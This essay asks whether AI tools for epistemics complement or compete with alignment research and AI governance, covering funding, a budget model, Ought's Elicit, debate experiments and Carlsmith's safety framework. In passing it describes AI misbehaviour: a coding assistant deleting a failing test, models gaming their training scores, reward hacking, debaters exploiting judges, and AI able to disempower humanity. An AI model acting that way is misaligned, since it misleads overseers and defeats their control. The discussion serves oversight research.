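# Epistemic AI: an input to alignment research and AI governance, or a rival to them?

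## What it means for reasoning tools to help or compete with safety work

Epistemic AI, also called "AI for epistemics", means AI systems and tools meant to improve people's beliefs, forecasts and decisions. For example, a journalist might paste a minister's claim about crime into a checking tool and get back the original statistics with a note on whether they support the claim. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the field as AI tools and services that help people work out what is true. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide by Zershaaneh Qureshi for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives fact checkers and forecasting systems as examples and, more speculatively, tools for reasoning about ethics. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) also includes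 the work of getting people to trust AI findings neither too little nor too much.

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. If a coding assistant asked to fix a bug deletes the test that exposes it, alignment research includes finding out why and training the next version differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that not all definitions of alignment are compatible. Many mention an AI's goals and values, but scientists cannot yet say what goals, if any, current systems have, so much research in practice is limited to "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether the relevant intentions are those of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole.

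AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that steer how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have committed under the European Union's code of practice for AI to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) adopts a much broader definition from a United Nations report, which covers any initiative to address AI's challenges and risks, including attempts to harness its potential. There is more point in asking whether reasoning tools compete with governance under the narrower definition, because even a fact checker could count as governance under the broader one.

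People compare epistemic AI, alignment research and AI governance because all three are proposed ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for epistemic tools on that basis. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. Better forecasts and advice might help people foresee such threats in time to plan for them.

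The three also share funders. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, ran a separate forecasting fund until 30 March 2026. It now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety research and AI governance among the areas that fund supports. EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, opened a Transformative AI Fund in 2026 that mainly funds technical AI safety and governance, as well as "areas that support these", such as forecasting. This wording suggests that forecasting is funded because it helps the other two.

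People deciding what to work on face the same choice. The 80,000 Hours careers site lists "Power-seeking AI systems" as a core problem and "AI-enhanced decision making" as an emerging priority in the same menu. Qureshi would like perhaps a few hundred more people to work on these tools, but tells readers that they might do even more good working on one of the charity's top problems. Forethought is keener and wants around 30% of the people who work on existential risk to focus now on AI tools of this general sort.

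### Three questions that "complement or rival" runs together

Some of this disagreement comes from the wording. The question of whether a tool is a complement or a rival to safety work combines three questions, about value, resources and jobs, and the answers can differ for the same tool.

In terms of value, whether a tool helps or competes with safety work depends on whether it makes additional alignment research or governance work worth more or less. A search tool that finds every published experiment on a training method saves an alignment team from repeating one, so each additional researcher who joins the team achieves more. A system that designs and runs the experiments itself may leave an additional researcher with less to contribute.

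A tool competes with safety work for resources if it draws on the same money, people or computing power. Even complements can compete this way, as printers and paper do for an office budget although neither is much use alone. How much the competition hurts depends on which resource is short, and that may not be money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, forecasts about $1 billion in AI grants that year from the organisation's main funding partner and attributes delays to a shortage of staff who can find and vet projects. It estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

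The post was a job advertisement, so its author had reason to stress the need for applicants. One reader asked why, if money was plentiful, anyone could name five AI safety organisations able to absorb another $10 million. The author replied that some groups with room for more money still needed someone to investigate them, while others could use it well, but not well enough to meet the funder's minimum return. The second part of that answer concedes the objection, because a funder needs a minimum return when money has other good uses. EA Funds sees a different shortage, of organisations that can use money productively and founders to start them.

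If people are scarcer than money, a grant to a forecasting start-up costs alignment research little money, but it takes up some weeks of a grantmaker's attention and a founder who might otherwise have worked on alignment. Qureshi wants "particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people" for epistemic tools, and EA Funds says much the same kind of people are missing everywhere else. Epistemic tools may also come to compete with alignment experiments for computing power, since both run on the same chips. Forethought expects that as AI systems do more of the work of developing epistemic tools, the ability to pay for large amounts of computation will increasingly decide who can build the best ones.

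Whether a reasoning tool replaces people's jobs is easier to judge one task at a time. Saylor Academy's *Profit Maximization*, a chapter from an economics textbook, describes how the number of secretaries per professor has fallen dramatically since the 1970s, as professors began doing secretarial work on their own computers. Computers made professors more productive and reduced how much a secretary could add. A tool that reads and summarises draft laws could have a similar effect in a policy institute. It would take over the junior analyst's first week of work on a project and give the senior analyst, who decides what to recommend, time for more projects. Whether the tool "replaces governance work" has no single answer, because it replaces only a task. The effect on the institute depends on what else the junior analyst was there to do, which may include training to become a senior analyst.

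### Splitting a budget of 100

In economics, tools complement direct work if having more of them makes each extra unit of that work add more to the result. They substitute for it if having more of them makes each extra unit add less, because the tools do the same job.

In symbols, let *Y* be the output, *D* the amount of direct work (alignment research, say) and *E* the amount of tools. The contribution of an extra unit of direct work is the partial derivative ∂*Y*/∂*D*. How that contribution changes as tools increase is the cross-partial derivative:

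∂²*Y* / ∂*E*∂*D*

If it is positive, tools and direct work are complements. If it is negative, they are substitutes.

Now give a funder a budget of 100 to split between tools and direct work, so that *D* = 100 − *E*, and suppose that tools multiply what the researchers do:

*Y* = *D*(1 + *E*/50)

With no tools, an extra unit of direct work adds 1 to output. With 25 units of tools it adds 1.5. The cross-partial is 1/50, which is positive, so these are complements. But every unit that goes on tools is a unit that no researcher gets. Substituting 100 − *E* for *D* gives

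*Y* = 100 + *E* − *E*²/50

and output climbs from 100 to a peak of 112.5 at *E* = 25, then falls. At *E* = 50 it is back to 100, with twice the productivity and half the researchers. A funder who went on to spend 75 on tools would end up with 62.5, a good deal worse than having never heard of them.

Suppose next that the tool is weaker, and the multiplier is 1 + *E*/200. The cross-partial is now 1/200, which is still positive, so the two are still complements and every researcher would still be glad to have the tool. Yet the best amount to spend on it is zero, because moving the first unit of money from direct work to tools loses 1 unit of output and gains only 100 × 1/200, or half a unit, compared with 2 units for the stronger tool. Textbooks call this a corner solution. Saylor Academy notes the equivalent case for a firm, in which the best number of workers to hire can be zero.

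| Spent on tools | Strong complement, *D*(1 + *E*/50) | Weak complement, *D*(1 + *E*/200) | Tool that does the same job, *D* + 2*E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 108 | 94.5 | 110 |
| 25 | 112.5 | 84.4 | 125 |
| 50 | 100 | 62.5 | 150 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 34.4 | 175 |

The size of the budget matters as much as the quality of the tool. If the multiplier is 1 + *kE*, where *E* is spending on tools, and the total budget is *B*, then some spending on tools raises output only if *k* × *B* is greater than 1. With a budget of 400, the best amount to spend on the weak tool rises from nothing to 100, and output is 450, compared with 400 from direct work alone. A larger budget favors tools because a search tool, for example, costs about as much to build for ten researchers as for a thousand. A field that expects to grow quickly, as AI safety does, therefore has some reason to reconsider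 tools that it was right to turn down when it was small. But the money first has to turn into working researchers, and according to EA Funds that is the difficult step.

The last column of the table shows a plain substitute, in which output is *D* + *cE* and each unit of tools does the work of *c* units of research. The whole budget should go to tools if *c* is greater than 1, and to research if *c* is less than 1. The cross-partial of this formula is zero, since a researcher adds 1 however many tools there are, but it becomes negative once the total has diminishing returns. If the value of the work is the square root of *D* + *cE*, one more unit of research adds about 0.05 when the total is 100, and about 0.025 when tools have pushed the total to 400.

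Whether a tool deserves money depends on how much it adds per dollar, compared with what the same dollar would have done elsewhere. The sign of the cross-partial, which shows whether the tool raises or lowers the marginal value of alignment research, doesn't measure that. A funder may therefore do best to give everything to a substitute and nothing to a complement. Calling a tool a complement to alignment research doesn't justify a grant without an estimate of how much it helps.

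The sign is useful for another decision, which is what to do once the tools exist. Saylor Academy derives the rule for a firm that acquires more machines: it should hire more workers if machines and labour are complements and fewer if they are substitutes. A safety funder can likewise use the sign to decide whether the arrival of good AI research tools is a reason to pay for more human researchers or for fewer.

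Even then, the test needs some care, because safety has no natural unit and the sign of the cross-partial can depend on the scale. If progress is measured in proportional terms, by taking the logarithm of *Y*, the strong complement becomes log *D* + log(1 + *E*/50), which has a cross-partial of zero. The tool no longer makes an extra researcher more valuable, though only the scale has changed. Economists have long known that the test is crude. *Direct Complementarity* (Weinstein, 2020) traces it as far back as Auspitz and Lieben in 1889, and introduces it as what one might "naively" try for consumers' preferences. The best split of the budget is more robust. It stays at 25 on either scale, because the logarithm of output is highest where output is highest.

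### Tools that companies would build anyway

The arithmetic so far assumes that the tool will exist only if the funder pays for it. That is doubtful for much of epistemic AI, because companies can sell research assistants and trading firms will pay for good forecasts. Qureshi treats this commercial demand as a serious objection to working on such tools, and grants that the objection is partly right.

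*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes how a funder's effort can be wasted. Businesses may already have taken the best opportunities. They may also respond to a charitable project by doing less themselves, so that the project replaces work that would have happened anyway. Or AI may soon make the tool so cheap to build that an early version was hardly worth building.

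In these cases the funder is paying to have the tool sooner. Suppose the 100 units in the budget example cover one year. A funder who spends 25 on the strong tool at the start of January gets 112.5 units of output by the end of December. But a company may be about to release an equally good tool in April, at a negligible price. A funder who waits for it can keep all 100 units in direct work, at the ordinary rate for three months and at one and a half times that rate for the other nine, which produces 137.5 units over the year. Buying early then yields 25 fewer units, even though the tool complements direct work as well as before. The purchase breaks even only if it brings the tool forward by nine months.

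Forethought guesses that a funder could gain a few weeks or months on products with an obvious market and many months or even years on some with a weaker one, but almost never decades. Qureshi points out that a product can arrive long after it becomes possible. The technology behind the mRNA vaccines was proven by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines didn't arrive until late 2020. Vaccines must pass clinical trials that software doesn't need, so the example probably overstates the delay an AI research assistant would face.

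A better defense of early investment is that some months matter more than others, whereas in the example, a unit of output in January counts the same as one in November. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a speed-up that soon fades can be vital if it comes at a crucial moment, and that an early lead may also compound, with one advance bringing the next closer. Qureshi imagines tools for verifying agreements arriving a few months sooner, in time for companies or countries to settle safety commitments before anyone has built the dangerous systems. A three-month lead could then be worth far more than the 25 units of output given up for it. The weakness of this defense is that the funder must know roughly when the crucial moment will come and which tool will be needed.

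The idea of buying time for safer technologies predates the present AI industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors could be developed before new biological weapons. He called this differential technological development, or differential development for short. A later journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, recommends a similar policy for synthetic biology and AI, with low-emission energy technology as the precedent. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt adopt only the speeding-up part of this approach. They observe that anyone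 can build a useful tool without asking permission, whereas slowing a technology down requires agreement and creates opponents.

The word "relative" matters in that definition. If a forecasting project also helps AI developers build systems that plan better, and planning ability is part of the danger, then both the tool and the threat arrive sooner and the gap between them may not widen. Qureshi accepts that this could happen with forecasting and considers fact checking much safer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also consider automated negotiation safer, since it is not on the main path of AI progress, but they expect that automating research in one area could spill over into others.

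Funders can use these considerations to choose projects. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI forecasting and reasoning tools, and its *Request for Proposals* asked for work that adds "something that AI companies may not provide by default". The funder assumed that companies would reduce invented citations on their own, because customers notice them. It wanted help with subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. Finnveden's advice to people starting projects is blunter: "Avoid building stuff that others will build better." By this standard, a forecaster for financial markets is a poor use of charitable money and one for rare catastrophes is a better use, even if both would help a safety researcher equally.

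For any particular tool, then, the phrase "complement or rival" comes apart into three questions that evidence could settle:

1. With the tool in use, is one more alignment researcher or governance specialist worth more than before, or less? The comparison is with what they would have had without the project, including anything that companies would have sold them by then.
2. Which money, people and computing power does the tool take up, and would alignment research or AI governance otherwise have had them?
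3. Which task does the tool take over from a person, and what does that person do afterwards?

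## Elicit and the overlap between research tools and oversight research

Elicit is an AI research assistant. If someone asks whether to take iron supplements, Elicit finds academic papers on the question and puts details such as the number of participants into a table. Ought, the non-profit lab that first built Elicit, presented it both as a tool for better reasoning and as alignment research. Ought's *Elicit*, an early progress report, describes the tool's training method as better for reasoning in the short run and for alignment in the long run.

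The link to alignment is scalable oversight, the problem of how people can judge AI work that they couldn't check unaided. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and if the raters can't tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, the model learns to be convincing. Someone reading medical research outside their field is in much the same position as those raters, so a method that helps one might help the other.

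### Splitting a question into parts

Ought's approach was factored cognition, which splits a question into parts small enough for people to check each one without seeing the rest. For example, to find out whether a drug trial was double-blind, one worker could look for a placebo in a single paragraph while another checked whether the doctors knew who was taking it. If this works, an overseer can trust an answer that nobody could have checked as a whole.

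Ought first tested the idea on people rather than AI systems, using two web apps described in Ought (2018). In Mosaic, participants broke questions into smaller questions. Ought dropped that structure in Relay to see how people would divide up the work on their own.

The most detailed results came from an experiment on film reviews that Ought (2020) published. An expert read a whole review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with subclaims and quotations to support the claim. A second expert picked quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed. Participants made 2,722 judgments on 49 claims.

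Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, the method classified 69% of claims correctly, and 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true. But 14 of the 24 true claims failed. Ought had also chosen the pass mark after seeing the data, and two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55% accuracy, little better than guessing.

Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full review, Ought describes such cases as

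*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quotation should believe the claim, but should reject it after seeing the review. The second expert couldn't easily correct this, because the context was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and a rebuttal was limited to about 200.

Ought hoped that arguments with more steps would help. They would leave more room for context, but every step must pass, so each added step is another chance for a true claim to fail. Suppose judges correctly pass a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent. A true claim supported by four sound steps, about the average for the longest arguments in the experiment, then passes 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With 20 steps, it passes only 12% of the time. Longer arguments therefore need more reliable judges, but Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

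Evans (2020) announced these results to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, one of those researchers, replied that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. By then Ought had finished this line of experiments, at the end of 2019, and had built the first version of Elicit, which helped people make forecasts. Its staff came to think that the hard part of making a good forecast was usually the research behind it, and they turned Elicit into a research assistant.

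### Supervising the process, and selling the product

Elicit kept the idea of small, checkable steps, which Ought called supervising process rather than outcomes. The developer decides what the steps should be and trains the system to do each one well, instead of rewarding it for its final result, such as a high rating from the reader.

Ought had two arguments for this. One is that many important questions have no outcome available to train on. Ought's example is "Does this plan have problematic long-term consequences?", whose answer nobody will know for years. The other is that a system trained on final scores has an incentive to game whatever produces them, and a capable enough system might do so in dangerous ways. If people understand what each component does and why, they have less need to rely on the score.

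Ought recognised that this approach is vulnerable to competition. Training a whole system on its final score almost always raises that score, and in fields such as image recognition, systems trained this way have displaced ones built from meaningful parts. The training also changes what the parts do. A component built to look for placebos may keep that label but end up doing whatever makes the final answer look best. A company whose customers compare final answers has a constant incentive to train its product this way.

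Elicit became such a company in September 2023. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and that most of its staff had moved there. Three board members with no stake in the new company, including the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Owain Evans, made the decision. They argued that Elicit could raise money and grow more easily as a company. It had already raised $9 million. Elicit would keep Ought's mission of using machine learning to help people reach good answers to challenging questions. The board's short announcement didn't mention alignment.

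Ought said in August 2022 that about 10,000 people used Elicit each month and that users reported saving one to two hours a week. These figures show that people liked the tool, but they don't measure its accuracy. One user who searched in familiar fields found that Elicit missed studies it should have picked up. Ought was checking accuracy with users' ratings and paid contractors, and expected to run something like a randomised trial "at some point".

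### Finnveden's argument that the two fields overlap

A year after the sale, Lukas Finnveden's 2024 Forethought essay on AI for epistemics made a more general case for research that serves both aims. It covers three areas of alignment research: scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and eliciting latent knowledge. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation studies whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can learn to do better than the supervisor. Anthropic later gave this problem to AI agents. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report and reward honesty directly. For example, a model trained to predict share prices might work out a great deal about the companies involved, but its developer would see only the predicted prices.

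Finnveden argues that progress in these areas would also make AI better at informing people, and that it would help most where feedback is poor. He contrasts "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy, with "building", which includes coding, robotics and AI research. Engineers can test a robot and see whether it falls over, but a government considering an AI treaty can't run repeated trials to see how often the treaty holds. Treaty analysts therefore gain more from a method that makes AI advice trustworthy without test results. Finnveden suspects, without being confident, that it is good for understanding to advance faster than building, because new technologies bring accidents and misuse.

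The division is less clean than the examples of the robot and the treaty suggest, and Finnveden accepts that there are exceptions. AI researchers can easily check some things, such as whether a model's test score went up, but they get poor feedback on others, such as whether a line of work will still matter in two years. Better oversight of hard-to-check work would help there too. The overlap argument holds as long as understanding gains more than AI research does, which is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference.

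Finnveden also proposes judging projects by whether the work will still matter as models improve. It may not if more computing power would solve the problem anyway. AI researchers call this the bitter lesson, that general methods using a lot of computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human expertise. As part of the same test, he advises against working on what others will build better, such as more capable AI agents.

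Elicit looks weaker by this test than the research it came from. Finnveden's example of an "insufficiently ambitious" project is a tool that automatically finds and combines randomised medical trials, because it could work perfectly and still do little to speed up strategic thinking. He doesn't name Elicit, but Elicit is for reviewing scientific literature. He also expects good forecasting systems to choose their own steps rather than follow a fixed sequence, which counts against assembling a tool from hand-designed parts.

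Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth do better. Companies have less reason to pay for them, and more computing power doesn't replace the human participants. They are also hard to postpone because researchers can't make people forget how past events turned out, though they may one day be able to test a model's forecasts of those events by training it only on older data.

### What happens when AI systems argue in front of people

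The best-known method that could be tested this way is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims about the disease before and after questioning two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, over three rounds. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Sceptics gained 7.0 points and those with mainstream views gained 6.9. Strong prior beliefs didn't stop people from learning, which is encouraging for public reasoning.

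In another 448 sessions, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer. Their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Participants who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

But a real research assistant isn't wrong half the time, so this comparison favours debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic comparison in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them that the AI model helping them was usually right. Its initial answers were right on three questions out of four. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and the difference in improvement between the groups wasn't statistically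 significant. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every initial answer.

Reading both sides did help when the model was wrong. That help may be worth having if a missed error does much more harm than a needless doubt, as it would for someone choosing a medical treatment. The result is more worrying for oversight, because as models improve, accepting the model's answer becomes harder to beat on average, while the rare errors may become more serious. The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, were already old when the paper came out, and stronger ones might argue more persuasively for either the right answer or the wrong one.

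*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants read debates about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a single adviser. The 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, and the percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, which is too small to distinguish a final score of 57.6% from guessing with much confidence.

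The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This matters more for oversight than for public reasoning, where citizens reading a debate only need to judge it well themselves. A developer training a model needs verdicts on far more answers than people can read, and will want AI judges to supply most of them.

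A simpler aid than debate may work as well or better. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the accuracy of sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. However, people did better than the checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. They averaged 69.3% on these when working alone and 73.3% when shown the checker's search results and quotations from web pages. Around 70 participants used each version of the aid.

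Also showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict brought no significant gain. It helped them when the checker was right and misled them when the checker was wrong. A one-round debate didn't help either. The best method overall, with 91.3% accuracy, was to accept the checker's confident verdicts and send the rest to several people who had seen the evidence.

This result matters for both aims, because developers can use the better labels to train and test models, and designers of public fact-checking tools have a reason to show sources before verdicts. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, after participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate than working alone.

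### Where the aims come apart

One piece of research can serve both aims when it studies how people judge claims they can't test, with help from an AI that may be wrong. The experiments above all do this, though none shows that debate would make a powerful model honest. The debaters argued for assigned answers, and nobody was training them against these judges. In training, a model rewarded for every win has thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge. Carro and colleagues cite evidence in both directions. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task, while another team found that debaters learned to exploit the judge. A tool for the public can be worthwhile if it helps on average, but oversight of a dangerous system has to work when the system is trying to defeat it. It also has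 to work on broader questions than a single factual claim, such as whether the whole system is safe.

A commercial tool moves away from oversight when convenience and checking conflict. Busy customers may well prefer a verdict to quotations, although the DeepMind study suggests that quotations protect better against errors. Elicit's customers also want good answers about published science from a tool that has no motive to deceive them, and a company can meet that demand without studying what happens when an AI system misleads its overseer. It could still do that research, but it would have to pay for it with money its investors expect it to spend on growth.

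The main thing Elicit took from alignment research was people. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,593,333 grant to Ought because it considered factored cognition relevant to alignment, according to a copy of the grant page in Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Three years later Elicit could raise its own money and no longer needed safety funders. But most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years. Some of those staff might have left oversight research anyway, given how inconclusive the film-review experiment was.

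Another objection is that a good research assistant helps the people who make AI more powerful. Andreas Stuhlmüller, one of the researchers on the film-review experiment, answered it in a discussion of *Ought's theory of change*. If Elicit is useful enough to speed up capabilities research noticeably, he argued, it should be just as useful to safety researchers, and it might also draw the field toward systems that are easier to align. Ought would favor altruistic users and watch for misuse. He also wanted Ought to give safety researchers extra support, but conceded that it wasn't yet doing this very well.

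The reply shows that both kinds of research would speed up, which isn't enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on safety, and that Elicit saves each of them two hours in a 40-hour week. Capabilities research gains the equivalent of 50 people and safety research gains 5. The ratio stays at ten to one, and dangerous systems arrive sooner. Elicit would then complement safety work, yet the world may be no safer. Stuhlmüller's argument therefore depends on the tool helping safety researchers more than others, or on other developers copying its step-by-step design. A company that sells to anyone who reads scientific papers will find it hard to give safety researchers a larger benefit, and its competitors will copy the design only if it also gives better answers.

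## Carlsmith's proposal to use AI labour for AI safety

Safety research could gain ground on capabilities research if people deliberately directed AI's help towards it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued for doing this on a large scale in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He is concerned about loss of control, in which AI systems seek power against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. He thinks the danger is greatest with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

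### Three security factors

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), imagines that each AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" determine whether that happens:

- **Safety progress** extends the range. It includes alignment research, and also work such as better cybersecurity that leaves a rogue AI fewer ways to do harm.
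- **Risk evaluation** estimates where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and where the next model would fall.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to slow, steer or stop development when the next step would be unsafe.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. In the budget example's terms, these are complements, because a brighter flashlight helps explorers little if they can't stop walking, and being able to stop helps them more if they can see when to do it.

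Risk evaluation is one area where Carlsmith's proposal uses epistemic tools. He suggests that AI could design and run tests for dangerous abilities, and help write and check safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. He singles out forecasting because it gives clear numerical feedback. If a system assigns an 80% probability to each of a hundred events and only fifty happen, its developer knows that it is overconfident and can train it to do better.

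On capability restraint, Carlsmith suggests that better forecasts and advice could make individual developers more cautious. AI negotiators might also find deals that people had missed, or design ways for each side to verify that the other is keeping its promises.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) uses an example to show that restraint can depend heavily on what people believe about risk. In the example, your country and a rival could race to superintelligence. If your country wins, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and otherwise it leads the world. If the rival wins, the chance of extinction is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival.

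Suppose that a government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, a world they share at 75 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 and holding back is worth 67.5, so the government should hold back too. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 20, and the government should rush if it expects to win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

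But a government that puts the risk of rushing at 5% values rushing at 95, and will rush whatever its rival does. With these numbers, its risk estimate has to rise above 32.5% before holding back could be the better choice. A forecast it trusted might raise its estimate that far. The same forecast would not help a government that already believed the 50% figure, because that government needs assurance about its rival, through negotiation and verification.

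### Backdrop capacity

Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", for how well a civilisation functions in general. It includes wealth, health, trustworthy institutions and virtues such as prudence, as well as the quality of public discussion, forecasting and scientific understanding, and the availability of good advice. He thinks all of these affect the three security factors, but so diffusely that he doubts safety efforts should focus on them.

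By this standard, a system that forecasts when AI will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks is safety work, but a tool that lets a journalist check a minister's claim about crime probably isn't, even if it does a lot of good.

The boundary is hard to apply to products, because one forecasting system can answer questions about both cyberattacks and wheat harvests. Carlsmith also leaves it partly open. He says AI can help risk evaluation by improving "our collective epistemology", and refers readers to Finnveden's essay on AI for epistemics. The distinction works better for uses than for tools. A safety funder who accepts this distinction would leave companies to build the general forecaster, and would pay to have it answer questions about AI risk and to get the answers to people who can act on them.

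One commenter on the essay argued that wise AI advisers deserve more attention than Carlsmith gave them, because making particular decision-makers wiser is a much less diffuse project than making a civilisation wiser. That seems right, and it fits with Carlsmith's inclusion of advice under restraint. An adviser used by the ten people who decide whether a company trains its next model is as targeted as a safety test. Another commenter asked who evaluates the risk, who reads the results and why they would act on them. Carlsmith replied that he had left this out on purpose to keep the model simple. The omission matters for epistemic tools, because even a perfect forecast won't improve safety if the people running the project ignore it.

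### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Two feedback loops make Carlsmith's argument urgent. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do that research better. In the safety loop, people strengthen the three security factors with AI they can already use safely. They can then safely use more capable AI to strengthen the factors further. The goal is for the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. The drawback of restraint is that a developer that stops building more capable AI also stops getting better AI help with safety.

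The best time to use AI labour for safety is what Carlsmith calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but has no real option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Suppose a hundred safety researchers get a one-year pause. They would do a hundred researcher-years of work without AI's help, or the equivalent of five hundred if AI made each of them five times as productive. Anyone who can obtain only one pause should therefore want it inside the sweet spot.

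Carlsmith sees a weakness in this reasoning. Early restraint may make later restraint easier by giving governments and companies practice at coordinating. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race towards danger and stop only at the last moment.

The sweet spot may come at different times for different kinds of work. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help with coordination before it can do alignment research. If so, negotiation and verification tools could be useful while AI systems are still relatively weak and safe, which would be a good reason to start with them.

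But there may be no sweet spot, because AI capable of helping this much might already be capable of taking over. Or progress might be so fast that the sweet spot lasts only weeks. People might also fail to get useful safety work out of systems that could do it, or fail to notice that the sweet spot had begun, which would be a failure of risk evaluation. Carlsmith calls the stage beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and everyone's safety depends on those systems choosing not to.

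### The argument for using AI labour

Carlsmith's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI labour will greatly speed up work on AI capabilities.
2. Safety work that depends on human labour will then fall behind.
3. People will find it hard to hold capabilities back on a large scale for long.
4. So safety work must use AI labour too.

The first premise is the most likely to be true. Much capabilities research aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text, and AI systems can try many ways to improve it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers the consolation that AI systems which cheat on tests or flatter their users will also slow capabilities research, so companies have a reason to fix those faults. The stakes are higher in safety research, though, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may get no second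 chance after relying on a mistaken safety case.

The second premise holds only if making AI safe takes a lot of work. A few human researchers might be enough for an easy problem, but Carlsmith doesn't want to count on that. On a hard problem, AIs could do far more work than people. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay more hopeful about AI risk than Carlsmith's, gives the example of 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers working at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 researcher-years of thinking per year. Experiments would still take time to run, so results would grow by less, but no human team could keep up. Human risk evaluators could also fall behind. If they need six months to assess a model and a more capable one appears every two months, each assessment will be out of date before it is finished.

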